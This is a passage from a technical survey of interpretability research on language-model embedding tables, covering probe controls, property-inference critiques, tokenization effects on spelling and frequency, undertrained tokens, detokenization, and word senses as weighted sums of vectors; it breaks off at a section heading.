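In running text, the same words usually appear in a probe's training and test data, so a probe can score well by memorizing them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave each word type a random grammatical tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags, and used it for every occurrence of the word. "Dog" might be a preposition throughout. A probe can learn this control task only by memorizing each word's tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

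They tested this on the first context-dependent layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model that was not a transformer:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network is slightly more accurate than the linear probe, at 97.3 percent against 97.2. But its result is weaker evidence about ELMo, because a network that large can learn almost any labelling of the words.

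Pimentel and colleagues objected that it is strange to penalize a probe for memorizing, because memorization is part of knowing a language. They also pointed out that the ideal probe for a control task is a lookup table with no trained parameters, which returns the tag a word had in the training data and gives any new word the most common tag.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raised another objection. It tests a model by training a prompt for it instead of a separate classifier. The method scored 74 percent on random tags, 20 points below its score on real ones. That gap, its selectivity, ranked it as the worst probe in the study, although another of the study's tests suggested that it was the best. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't contain random labels. The doubt is justified for word vectors, because a vector identifies its word and the random label depends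 only on the word.

Selectivity can be negative at the input layer. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained a network on ELMo's layer 0, where a word has the same vector in every sentence. The network scored 93.7 percent on real tags and 96.3 percent on random ones. The random task is easier in one respect, because a word always has the same random tag, whereas the real tag of a word like "saw" depends on the sentence.

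Voita and Titov therefore measured how much effort the probe needs. In their setup, a sender has the vectors and their labels, a receiver has only the vectors, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits a small batch, and both train the same probe on it. The sender then uses the probe's predictions to compress the next batch, both retrain on everything sent so far, and the process repeats. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the vectors, the probe learns it early, and every later batch takes fewer bits. At ELMo's layer 0, the real tags took 173 kilobits and the random tags 302. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of ten versions of the probe, but the real tags had the shorter code in all ten. The vectors had a clear structure related to grammatical class that the accuracy scores did not show.

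Researchers can also keep the real labels and replace the vectors with random ones. Zhu and Rudzicz showed that, in theory, this control has nearly the same error as the control with random labels. They report that the two controls also agree closely in practice, but the correlations between them were only 0.09 to 0.16 across more than 10,000 probe settings. They call these correlations high because accuracy and loss were about as weakly correlated when both scored the same control, which seems a low standard.

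*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the standard check. For properties of word types, such as concreteness, testing a probe on new words already makes memorized labels useless. The probe can still rely on shortcuts that carry over to new words, such as the "-tion" ending of many abstract nouns.

A good control is therefore designed around the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning are useful when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning are useful more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. For its control, the study therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is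 perfect, the probes trained on the real labels still beat the control by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. For word embeddings, a researcher could similarly shuffle the ratings only among words with the same ending and similar frequency.

### Presence and use

Even with ideal controls, a probe can show only that information is present in an accessible form. If an embedding table stored concreteness in one column, and nothing later in the model depended on that column, a linear probe would predict concreteness perfectly, yet erasing the column would leave the model's output unchanged. A model may also use a pattern that a linear probe misses, because transformer blocks contain nonlinear networks.

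### Property inference

Property inference is the use of probes to predict a whole list of a word's properties at once. The properties come from feature norms, and three sets are especially common:

| Norms | Words | Features | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| McRae (2005) | 541 | 2,526 | Listed properties of concrete nouns |
| Buchanan (2019) | 4,436 | 3,981 | Listed properties of nouns, adjectives, verbs and other words |
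| Binder (2016) | 534 | 62 | Rated words on scales such as "taste" and "bright" |

In the McRae norms, the features of "raven" include "bird", "animal" and "scavenger". On average, a word has only 13.4 of the 2,526 features, so nearly all the entries are zero. The Binder norms have a rating for every word on every scale. The table's figures for the Binder norms leave out a duplicate word and three scales with missing ratings.

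In *Prediction is not Explanation*, Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) tested how much property inference reveals about BERT's input layer. They took each word's vector from layer 0, averaging the vectors of the pieces when the tokenizer had split a word. They trained probes on nine tenths of the words and tested them on the rest, repeating this with a different tenth held out each time until every word had been tested.

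Their main probe was partial least squares regression. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, more than the number of words in the McRae or Binder norms, so an ordinary linear regression could fit the training words perfectly even if their features were random. Partial least squares restricts the probe to a small number *k* of directions:

1. Subtract the average from every dimension and every feature.
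2. Find the direction in the embedding space and the weighted combination of features that have the highest covariance, which means that they vary together most strongly.
3. Use each word's position along that direction to predict the features, and subtract what this explains.
4. Repeat until there are *k* directions.

Here is an invented example with two dimensions, one feature ("is an animal") and *k* = 1. The training words are "dog" (2, 1), "cow" (2, −1), "chair" (−2, 1) and "spoon" (−2, −1). The dimensions already average zero. The feature averages 0.5, so after subtraction it is 0.5 for the animals and −0.5 for the objects. With a single feature, the best direction is the sum of the vectors, each multiplied by its feature value:

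0.5 × (2, 1) + 0.5 × (2, −1) − 0.5 × (−2, 1) − 0.5 × (−2, −1) = (4, 0)

This points along the first dimension. The feature rises from 0 to 1 as that dimension goes from −2 to 2, or by 0.25 per unit. For a new word "horse" at (1, 3), the probe predicts 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.75. The 3 has no effect, because the second dimension had no relation to the feature among the training words.

Herasimchyk and colleagues set *k*, the number of directions, to 25 for McRae, 80 for Buchanan and 20 for Binder. Many earlier studies had used between 50 and 300. Increasing *k* from 25 to 300 for McRae raised the score on training words from 0.33 to 0.79 but slightly lowered the score on new words, from 0.25 to 0.24. Once the researchers had tuned both methods, a small neural network gave almost the same results as partial least squares. They expected this because both methods reduce each vector to *k* numbers.

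For McRae and Buchanan, the researchers took the ten features with the highest predictions for each word and calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of the word's features that they cover. If *h* of the ten are correct and the word has *n* features, this comes to

F1 = 2*h* / (10 + *n*)

A word with 14 features and three correct predictions scores 6/24 = 0.25. Some predictions count as wrong only because nobody thought to list the property. Derby and colleagues found that many of the unlisted properties their model predicted were quite reasonable. For Binder, the measure was the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings.

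### Real, shuffled and perfect features

Herasimchyk and colleagues compared the real scores with a shuffled score and a ceiling. For the shuffled score, they gave each word random features but kept the number of features it had. For the ceiling, they had the probe predict the norms from an exact copy of the norms instead of from BERT's vectors.

| Norms | Real features | Shuffled features | Ceiling |
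|---|---|---|---|
| McRae (F1) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Buchanan (F1) | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Binder (rank correlation) | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The ceiling for McRae is low even though the input is an exact copy of the answers. One reason is that 67 percent of the features each belong to only one word, so when that word is in the test set, the probe has no example from which to learn the feature. Another is that the probe is limited to 25 directions, which is too few to copy thousands of features.

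The researchers concluded that the scores depend more on the method's limits than on any knowledge in the embeddings. *LLMs Explain't* by Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), a follow-up with several of the same researchers, repeats the figures and draws a stronger conclusion, attributing the high scores to artefacts of the method and the structure of the datasets "rather than meaningful semantic knowledge".

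In Abdelhalim and colleagues' results, real features scored at least 2.4 times as high as shuffled ones on all three norms. These figures don't support their statement that shuffled features reached nearly the same scores as real ones. If the shuffled score counts as 0 percent and the ceiling as 100 percent, BERT's vectors reached 88 percent on McRae, 75 percent on Buchanan and 73 percent on Binder.

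The probe also probably learned nothing from BERT about the shuffled features. Random features have no relation to a new word's vector, so a probe can do no better than predict the most common features for every word. If the researchers had drawn the random features evenly from all 2,526, that strategy would have scored less than 0.01. A score of 0.10 suggests that common features were still common after the shuffling. Similarly, if most words in the Binder norms have higher ratings on some scales than on others, a probe that always predicted each scale's average rating would do better than chance.

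The real and shuffled datasets had much the same structure, and differed mainly in that each word had its own features in the real one. The shuffled score is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much of the real score comes from that structure. The improvement from 0.10 to 0.25 is good evidence that BERT's input vectors contain information related to what the words mean.

Herasimchyk and colleagues have a stronger case when they warn against comparing raw scores. BERT's table scored 0.25 on McRae and 0.74 on Binder, but the two scores use different measures and have very different ceilings. The gap therefore doesn't show that the table contains much more about perception than about the properties people list. The 0.25 also looks poor without its ceiling, but it is close to the best that this probe achieved with perfect input.

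### Replacing the categories with random ones

In another test, Abdelhalim and colleagues corrupted only the categories in the McRae norms. For "raven", they could replace "bird", "animal" and "scavenger" with three random categories, such as "fruit", "musical instrument" and "building", and leave the other features unchanged. The score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23, although they had expected a sharp drop. They infer that the probe is insensitive to meaning.

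However, the score is an average over all kinds of features, and most of them were still correct. A raven relabeled as a fruit keeps its other listed properties, and the probe can predict those as well as before. A fall of 0.02 means the probe lost about one correct prediction for every four words. Without knowing how many of the original correct predictions were categories, it is impossible to tell whether the probe lost a small share of those or most of them.

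The test does show that the overall score can be good even when the categories are completely wrong, so a good overall score isn't evidence that a table contains categories in particular. To test for categories, researchers would need to score them separately, once with the real categories and once with the random ones.

### Features made from word lengths

The most surprising result involved features that the researchers describe as nonsensical. They replaced each Binder rating with the difference in length between the word and the name of the scale. "Dog" has three letters and "taste" has five, so the new rating was 2. BERT's vectors predicted these numbers with a rank correlation of 0.71, almost as high as the 0.74 for real ratings. (The text of the study gives 0.73, which is the ceiling in its table of results.)

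An embedding table could contain information about word length, even though length has nothing to do with taste. The rows of many models hold some information about spelling. Long words also tend to be rarer, and the tokenizer splits more of them into pieces. Averaging several rows that point in different directions gives a vector with a smaller norm, which could help a probe recognize split words. If a probe predicts length for new words, the vectors do contain information related to length. Length is therefore a poor choice for a test that is supposed to contain no information, and the shuffled features are better.

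There may also be a less interesting explanation. The study's description suggests that the correlation compares the order of the scales within each word, and a probe could get much of that order right from the names of the scales, without using the word's vector. Scales with long names get high ratings for nearly every word of ordinary length. "Communication", another of Binder's scales, has 13 letters, so its rating is 10 for "dog" and 8 for "horse", while the ratings for "taste" are 2 and 0.

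A different measure supports this explanation. Neighbourhood accuracy finds the ten words in the norms whose features are most similar to those predicted for a word, and counts how many are among the word's true ten nearest neighbours. A probe that predicts the same features for every word does poorly on this measure. On the length features, BERT's vectors scored 0.30, compared with 0.19 for random features and a ceiling of 0.95. On the real Binder ratings they scored 0.56, with a ceiling of 0.92. So the vectors seem to contain a little information about word length and considerably more about the properties people rated.

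Even so, the correlation of 0.74 is not a measure of meaning. Earlier studies treated such correlations as evidence of semantic knowledge, but this experiment shows that a nearly identical value can arise without such knowledge. Studies that report only a rank correlation should at least compare it with the correlation from a probe that predicts the average ratings for every word.

### Similar words or individual properties

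Herasimchyk and colleagues accept that BERT's vectors and the norms have something in common, but argue that it is similarity between words rather than knowledge of individual properties. If the training words include "crow" and "eagle", and the row for "raven" lies close to both, a probe can predict from that closeness alone that a raven has feathers, has a beak and lays eggs. The probe could succeed with "lays eggs" even if the table contained the category of birds but nothing about eggs. The neighbourhood scores fit this account, as they were well above those for random features on all three norms, at 0.37 against 0.19 for McRae, 0.18 against 0.02 for Buchanan and 0.56 against 0.19 for Binder.

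This is the strongest part of their case, and it applies to any probe of properties that tend to occur together. But it concerns which meanings the table contains, and so presupposes that the table contains some. A vector can carry accessible information only through its position relative to other vectors. If birds lie close enough together for a simple probe to recognize a new one, the table contains the category "bird" in the only sense the claim could have. The researchers say that BERT's embeddings represent similarities between members of a category, so it is misleading to call the scores an effect of dataset structure.

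Individual properties are harder to establish. Derby and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which word vectors predicted categories, such as that an apple is a fruit, more accurately than attributes, such as that it is red or round. We would expect this if probes rely mainly on similar words, because red things belong to many different categories and their names need not have similar vectors. A probe trained and tested only on fruit could not use the category as a shortcut. If it still predicted which fruits are red, the embedding table would contain information about their colour as well as their category.

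## Tokens that are not words: fragments, spelling and frequency

Clustering, projection and probing need one vector per word, but an embedding table has one row per token. Some words have several rows and most have none. A row also contains information about the token's spelling and frequency, which researchers can mistake for meaning.

### How byte-pair encoding splits a word

Byte-pair encoding turns a sample of text into an ordered list of merge rules, and the tokenizer applies these rules, in order, to any new word. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, use the example of "unhappiness", which a tokenizer might split into "un", "h" and "appiness". The following invented rules would produce this split:

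| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| (start) | u n h a p p i n e s s |
| s + s | u n h a p p i n e ss |
| u + n | un h a p p i n e ss |
| n + e | un h a p p i ne ss |
| ne + ss | un h a p p i ness |
| p + p | un h a pp i ness |
| a + pp | un h app i ness |
| i + ness | un h app iness |
| app + iness | un h appiness |

The token boundaries in "unhappiness" don't match its meaningful parts, which are "un", "happy" and "ness". A piece like "appiness" can exist as a step towards a token for the common word "happiness", which a further rule forms by joining "appiness" to an "h" that follows a space. That rule doesn't apply in "unhappiness" because the "h" has no space before it. Byte-pair encoding keeps the shorter tokens after each merge, and *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) found leftover fragments of this kind in the vocabularies of many models.

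### Words with several rows and words with none

Capital letters and spaces give a word like "dog" several tokens, and longer words vary even more. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, list these splits from a GPT tokenizer:

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| "dictionary" without a space before it | "d", "ictionary" |
| "dictionary" after a space | " dictionary" |
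| "dictionaries" without a space before it | "d", "iction", "aries" |
| "dictionaries" after a space | " diction", "aries" |
| "dicionary" (a misspelling) | "d", "icion", "ary" |

These five versions use eight different tokens, only one of which is the whole word. Kaushal and Mahowald estimate that a long word like this is split in over 200 different ways in a large body of text, counting all its forms and misspellings.

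Most words have no row of their own in the embedding matrix. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, combined three English word lists into 338,850 candidate words. Llama 2 7B represents 8,933 of them (2.6 percent) as single tokens, and Gemma 2 2B represents 28,006 (8.3 percent) this way. Many of the candidates are rare, so single-token words make up a much larger share of ordinary text.

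### Single-token words and averaged pieces

The simplest solution is to drop every word that lacks its own token, as Kozlowski and colleagues did with 59 of their 360 words. The remaining words are mostly common ones, whose rows have received the most training, so the results may overstate how much meaning the table contains for the whole vocabulary. Dropping words this way also excludes most technical terms and many names of people and places. Because each tokenizer has its own set of single-token words, two models may get different scores only because researchers tested them on different words.

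Other researchers average the rows of a word's pieces, as Herasimchyk and colleagues did for BERT. But training adjusts the row for "h" wherever "h" is a separate piece, so the row can contain little about happiness. Averaging can also make a similarity in spelling look like a similarity in meaning. Suppose two words have three pieces each and share one, and all five rows have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Each average then has length 1/√3, and the dot product of the two averages is 1/9, so their cosine is

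(1/9) / (1/√3 × 1/√3) = 1/3

This would make the two words unusually close neighbours in a table like Llama 3.1 8B's, where the average cosine is at most 0.03. That may be reasonable if the shared piece is "happi", but not if it is "h".

Kaplan and colleagues added multi-token words to Llama 2 7B's vocabulary, giving each word a new input row and a new output row. They derived these rows either by averaging the rows of the word's pieces or from the hidden state at its last piece. On Wikipedia text, the model correctly predicted the new tokens 7.1 percent of the time with averages and 17.1 percent with hidden states. On Arabic text, averages reduced the model's accuracy across all tokens from 53.5 to 21.1 percent, while hidden states kept it at 53.2 percent. The test changed both the input and output rows, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from the input rows.

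In *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) merged the pieces of words inside the model while it named terms from their definitions. Averaging the pieces near the start of Llama 3 8B lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions the model had previously answered correctly, compared with 6 points when they were averaged a quarter of the way through. A smaller loss from later merging is unsurprising, since fewer blocks remain to be disrupted, but the early loss is still large for an operation that is supposed to preserve a word's meaning.

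### Spelling

A model receives the token "cat" only as a number, which doesn't show that the word contains an "a". Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, nevertheless found spelling information in the input vectors. They trained a probe to spell 32,000 tokens letter by letter from their vectors and tested it on 1,000 others. It spelled 31.8 percent of the new tokens perfectly for RoBERTa-large and 32.9 percent for GPT-2 medium, but none when the vectors were random. Some of this success came from related words, since a probe that has learned to spell "dog" may guess "dogs" from its similar vector. When they removed each test token's 20 nearest neighbours and all forms of the same word from the probe's training data, the scores fell to 17.7 and 16.5 percent.

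Kaushal and Mahowald trained probes on an easier task, telling whether a token contains a particular letter. Guessing scores about 50, and their probes averaged 93.7 for GPT-J, 86.4 for RoBERTa and 67.6 for GloVe. Grammar accounts for part of this performance. About 12 percent of English words contain a "y", but 85 percent of adverbs do, so a probe can sometimes guess the letter from the word class. But probes given only grammatical and name categories scored 61.2, far below the probes for GPT-J.

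The many ways of splitting a word may explain more of how models learn spelling. A model trained on both " dictionary" and "d", "ictionary" can predict text better if it treats them alike, and information about how tokens are spelled is a general way to do this. In a small experiment with word2vec vectors, splitting 5 percent of words at random raised the letter score from 63.2 to 66.0, but splitting half of them lowered it to 62.3.

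In more recent models, the rows encode a token's first letter more reliably than the rest. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, trained a separate probe for each of the first five letters, using nonlinear probes because linear ones could not extract the letters. For Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, the probes identified the first letter of over 80 percent of tokens not used in training, but did worse with each later letter. When prompted with examples, Llama 3 8B spelled 94 percent of the tokens in full, so its transformer blocks must supply much of the spelling. These results are compatible with GPT-J's high score, because a row can indicate that a word contains an "n" without indicating where.

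There is less evidence about word length. Kaushal and Mahowald found letters easier to detect in short tokens, but this doesn't show that the rows encode length. The best evidence comes from Herasimchyk and colleagues, who had modest success predicting features based on word length from BERT's vectors.

Researchers disagree on whether extra spelling information helps a model. Itzhak and Levy trained a RoBERTa-large model starting from an embedding table that contained the spelling of every token. After 1,000 steps, its loss was within 0.01 of that of a model started from random rows. But *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that adding character information to token vectors improved models of several sizes, even on benchmarks unrelated to spelling. The results may differ because Itzhak and Levy provided the spelling only as a starting point, which training could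 overwrite.

### Grammatical class and endings

In *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) followed the input tables of Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B through training. They compared the distances between words in each table with a simple grammatical scheme, in which two words have distance 0 if they share a word class and 1 if they don't. They made the same comparison for verbs, grouped by the sentence patterns they fit. In Pythia, both matches peaked about 15 percent of the way through training, while the match for word endings took longer to peak. After the 15 percent point, the words that moved closest together were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals.

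Papadimitriou and Prince also compared the tables with human ratings of meaning. Distances in Pythia's table correlated at 0.56 with ratings of similarity, as between "car" and "truck", but only at 0.21 with ratings of relatedness, as between "car" and "road". GloVe scored 0.59 and 0.50. An input table can therefore match ratings of similarity almost as well as GloVe does even when, as in Pythia, it is separate from the output matrix. They studied only whole-word tokens, so their results don't cover words split into several tokens.

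### Frequency and vector length

Words of similar frequency rank also moved closer together in Pythia's embedding table during training. Among the 1,000 most common words, only the top 100 lost all trace of their random starting positions. Papadimitriou and Prince note that they can't fully separate frequency from grammar, because the most common words are mostly function words such as "the" and "of".

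Frequency is related to the length of a vector too. For word2vec, Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, showed that a word's squared length reflects how much the word reveals about its neighbours:

KL(w) = Σ P(c|w) log [P(c|w) / P(c)]

The sum over all context words *c* equals the average PMI between *w* and its neighbours. "The" can appear next to almost anything, so its average is low, while the average for "dachshund" is much higher. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites this and other work for the general rule that frequent tokens have shorter vectors.

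The rule doesn't hold for every language model. It fits GPT-2, where *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found a rank correlation of −0.63 between a token's count and the variance of the numbers in its row, which is closely related to the row's length. But in Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (*How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, 2026) found that length increases with frequency for most tokens. The typical length rises from 0.78 for the rarest tokens to 1.11 for quite common ones, then falls to 1.05 for the most common. Two of the three other current models they examined show a similar rise and fall, while in the third, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, length increases throughout.

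Tied weights may be one reason why the relationship between a token's frequency and the length of its row varies between models. Early in OLMo-1B's training, Lopardo and colleagues found that the rows of a separate input matrix had all stayed close to their original length. In a tied matrix, length rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then fell. Researchers therefore have to measure the relationship in each model.

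Where the length of embedding rows varies with token frequency, k-means with straight-line distance may group tokens partly by how common they are. Rescaling the rows to equal length only partly solves this. GPT-2 evens out the lengths with a normalization step before its first attention layer, but *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* found that information about frequency remained after this step.

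### Tokens that a model hardly saw in training

Developers often build a tokenizer from different text than they use to train the model. A username that appears thousands of times in the tokenizer's text gets its own token, but may be almost absent from the model's training text. Rumbelow and Watkins found that some of these tokens, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", made GPT models behave strangely. Many of the 141 "glitch tokens" on their list never occur in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, according to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026).

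The rows of tokens that never appear in training contain little or no meaning. In a separate input matrix, these tokens get no error signal, so their rows keep their random starting directions. The rows also keep their lengths, unless the training method gradually shrinks unused weights. In a tied matrix, which is also used for output, training pushes the rows of all unseen tokens in much the same direction, away from the model's typical hidden state. These rows can then form a tight cluster, even though the tokens have nothing in common except being absent from the training data.

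Land and Bartolo used these patterns to find undertrained tokens automatically. They picked the most suspicious 2 percent of each vocabulary and prompted the model to repeat each token. They counted a token as undertrained if the model always gave it a probability below 1 percent. This test confirmed 20 undertrained tokens in Llama 2 7B, 556 in Llama 3 8B and 2,450 in Qwen1.5 32B. The 2 percent limit seems to miss few undertrained tokens, since testing almost the whole vocabulary of an OLMo model raised the total only from 175 to 191.

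Zhang and colleagues provide a check on the method. Most tokenizers have a token for each of the 256 possible bytes, but 13 of these bytes can't occur in valid UTF-8 text. In all four models they examined, exactly those 13 had rows far shorter than those of trained tokens. Undertrained tokens are usually a small part of the vocabulary, so they shouldn't affect averages much, but they matter more when researchers examine individual clusters or neighbour lists.

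### How early blocks assemble a word from its pieces

When a word has no row of its own in the embedding matrix, the model must build its representation from the pieces, a step called detokenization. In a left-to-right model, the last piece is the first position with access to the whole word, so researchers look for the word's representation there.

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether Llama 2 7B distinguishes words from nonwords, which they made by shuffling the pieces of 10,000 real words. A simple probe did little better than chance in the first layers but reached 89 percent accuracy at layer 13. They then split single-token words into pieces ("cats" became "ca" and "ts") and compared the hidden state at the last piece with every row of the input table. By layer 15, the nearest row was that of the original word in over 80 percent of cases.

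For words with no row of their own, the researchers used a different test, copying the hidden state from the word's last piece into a prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. The model produced the correct word in up to 64 percent of cases when the hidden state came from layers 5 to 7. For 22.6 percent of the words, it failed with the hidden state from every layer.

Busigin and Pinter looked for the components responsible. They took the hidden state at the last piece of a split word, near the end of Llama 2 7B, and measured success by its cosine similarity to the hidden state of the same word as a single token. The cosine is 0.91 for "poor" split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error" split into "err" and "or". When the model fails to recover the word, its predictions can be badly wrong. After "advance" and "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" began "draft" or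 "diet".

The researchers used activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another to see what changes. "Poor" and "error" both end in the piece "or", so any difference at that position must come through attention to the first piece. The researchers copied attention's output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run, one layer at a time, and did the same for 6,409 such pairs. The effect was strongest at layer 1 (the second block, counting from 0). On average, patching that layer alone moved the final vector 53 percent of the way to the other word's.

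They then used 6,254 pairs with the same first piece, such as "folder" ("fo", "lder") and "food" ("fo", "od"). Copying attention's output now closed only 1 percent of the gap, while copying the output of the block's feed-forward network closed 53 percent. So attention brings information about the first piece to the last one, and the feed-forward network combines the two. Copying vectors from unrelated words closed only 8 and 12 percent of the gap in the two experiments, so disruption alone doesn't explain the effect. But copying one component's output closes only about half the gap, and disabling the first block's feed-forward network does about as much damage as disabling the second's. This suggests that the model assembles words mainly, but not only, in layer 1.

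Words split into more pieces take more layers to assemble. The last position has most of the necessary information by layer 2 for a two-piece word and by layer 6 for a six-piece word. Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in all twelve models they tested. Assembly took 1 to 5 layers in models with RoPE and 5 to 10 in models that learn a vector for each position, such as GPT-2.

The two studies disagree about how the feed-forward networks work. Kaplan and colleagues think the networks retrieve words from an internal lexicon. When they removed the few updates that matched the whole word, recovery of split words fell from 85 to 18 percent. Busigin and Pinter argue against retrieval because gradually increasing the network's output changed the result smoothly. But gradually increasing a lookup's output could also have a smooth effect, so this experiment doesn't settle the question. In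 either case, if a model stores the meaning of a word like "unhappiness", it does so in the weights of its blocks, not in the input table.

### Translations in multilingual models

Researchers can compare the rows of translations, such as "dog" and the French "chien", only if both words have rows. In many languages, a lot of words don't. With Qwen3.8's tokenizer, Zhang and colleagues found that 45 percent of the tokens in Amharic text were single bytes from characters the tokenizer had broken up, compared with 0.003 percent in Russian. These byte tokens also occur in rare Chinese characters and emoji, so their rows can't represent the meaning of any Amharic word.

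Even when "dog" and "chien" each have their own row, it isn't obvious that training would make the rows similar, because "dog" appears mostly among English words and "chien" among French ones. But names, numbers and texts that mix languages provide some shared context, and the transformer blocks process every language with the same weights, so the rows could still become similar.

*Hyperpolyglot LLMs* (2023) found that the input vectors of mT5, a multilingual model from Google, share a space of meanings across languages, although nobody designed the model to do this. XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, showed a different pattern, and the study does not establish why. Training on many languages can therefore give translations similar vectors, but doesn't always.

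## One input vector for a word with several meanings

A model retrieves the same row for "bank" whether the text is about a river or about money. How well a single row can represent a word depends partly on how different the word's meanings are.

### Homonymy, polysemy and vagueness

"Bank" is a homonym, a word with unrelated meanings. It can mean a business that looks after money or the land beside a river, and *Shades of meaning* (Cevoli, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) adds a third meaning, an aeroplane's tilting turn. "Break" is mainly a polyseme, a word with different but related senses. To break a vase is to shatter it, to break the news is to reveal it, and to break a horse is to tame it. *Lexical Semantics with Large Language Models* (Petersen and Potts, 2023) cites a 1978 proposal that every sense of "break" shares one deep meaning, roughly that something stops continuing as it was.

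A vague word has a single meaning that leaves details open. "She broke the vase" is true whether she dropped it or hit it with a hammer, but no dictionary would list these as two senses of "break".

The boundaries between the three are not sharp. According to Cevoli and colleagues, recent psychological theories treat homonymy and polysemy as a continuum, and teams of lexicographers can take many months to divide a word like "run" into senses. Petersen and Potts sort uses of "break" into 72 classes but doubt that the word has a fixed set of senses. One vector could at least represent what the senses of "break" have in common, whereas the meanings of "bank" share almost nothing.

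### A vector as a weighted sum of senses

Training adds up the error signals from every position where a token occurs, so sentences about rivers and sentences about money both change the row for "bank". For static word embeddings, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, worked out what the resulting mixture should look like. Imagine that someone labels every "bank" in the training text as money or river and trains a separate vector for each label, leaving all other vectors unchanged. If the two senses occur f₁ and f₂ times, the ordinary vector for "bank" is approximately

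**v**_bank ≈ [f₁ / (f₁ + f₂)] **v**_money + [f₂ / (f₁ + f₂)] **v**_river

The proof assumes that the topic of a text changes gradually and that a word is more likely to appear when its vector points in the direction of the current topic. It follows that a word's vector is the average of the vectors of the words around it, after a linear transformation that is the same for every word. If 80 percent of the passages containing "bank" are about money, those passages account for 80 percent of the weight in that average.

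Suppose **v**_money is (5, 0), **v**_river is (0, 5), and "bank" occurs 800 times in the money sense and 200 times in the river sense. Then

**v**_bank ≈ 0.8 × (5, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 5) = (4, 1)

This vector has a cosine of 0.97 with the money sense and 0.24 with the river sense. Its nearest neighbours would probably all be financial words. The river sense is still present, since a cosine of 0.24 is far higher than two random vectors would have in a space of several hundred dimensions.

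To test the theory, Arora and colleagues merged random pairs of words, replacing both words of a pair with the same invented word throughout Wikipedia. They trained vectors for the invented words and compared them with the predicted sums. For GloVe, the average cosine was 0.91 with 1,000 merged pairs and 0.77 when the pairs covered about 90 percent of the vocabulary. Two random words rarely have related meanings, so this is good evidence about homonyms like "bank" but weaker evidence about words like "break", whose senses are related.

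They also tested real words, using definitions and example sentences from WordNet, an electronic dictionary, to build a vector for each sense. They then measured how close each word's vector was to the nearest weighted sum of its sense vectors. The average cosine was 0.72 for GloVe and 0.73 for word2vec, whereas a random vector would score about 0.1 for a word with three senses. This supports the idea that word vectors are sums of sense vectors, but because the test allows any weights, it is not evidence that frequency determines them.

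### Recovering the senses

The vector (4, 1) doesn't reveal its own parts, because infinitely many pairs of vectors add up to it. Arora and colleagues solve this by using the rest of the vocabulary. The money sense of "bank" should point in much the same direction as "loan" and "deposit", and the river sense in much the same direction as "shore". Their method, sparse coding, looks for *m* directions **A**₁ to **A**ₘ that all words share, so that for every word

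**v** ≈ a₁**A**₁ + a₂**A**₂ + … + aₘ**A**ₘ

with at most *k* of the weights different from zero. The program alternates between choosing the best few directions for each word and adjusting the directions to reduce the total squared error. It resembles k-means clustering, except that a word can belong to several clusters at once. If the program finds the directions (1, 0), near financial words, and (0, 1), near words for rivers, it will express "bank" as 4 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1).

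Using about 2,000 directions in total, with five for each word, worked best. For "tie", one direction was close to "trousers" and "blouse", another to "scoreline" and "goalless", and another to "wires" and "cables". The fifth, close to "operatic" and "soprano", was a mistake, as the last one or two directions for a word often were. Rare senses, probably including the aeroplane sense of "bank", are hard to recover because they contribute so little to the vector that noise can hide them.

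In another test, the method had to pick out a word's true senses from a list of 20. When it chose four, 65 percent of its choices were correct and it found 75 percent of the true senses. Non-native English speakers performed similarly.

Petersen and Potts judged static vectors less favourably. The nearest neighbours of "break" were mostly other forms of the word, such as "breaks" and "breaking", and occasionally "shatter" or "crack". They suggest that something like a weighted average of so many senses ends up in an uninteresting part of the space. This is compatible with the results of Arora and colleagues, because an average can be separated into its senses even if its neighbours are uninformative. Neighbour lists are therefore a poor way to find out which senses a vector contains.

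### Sense sums in a language model's input vectors

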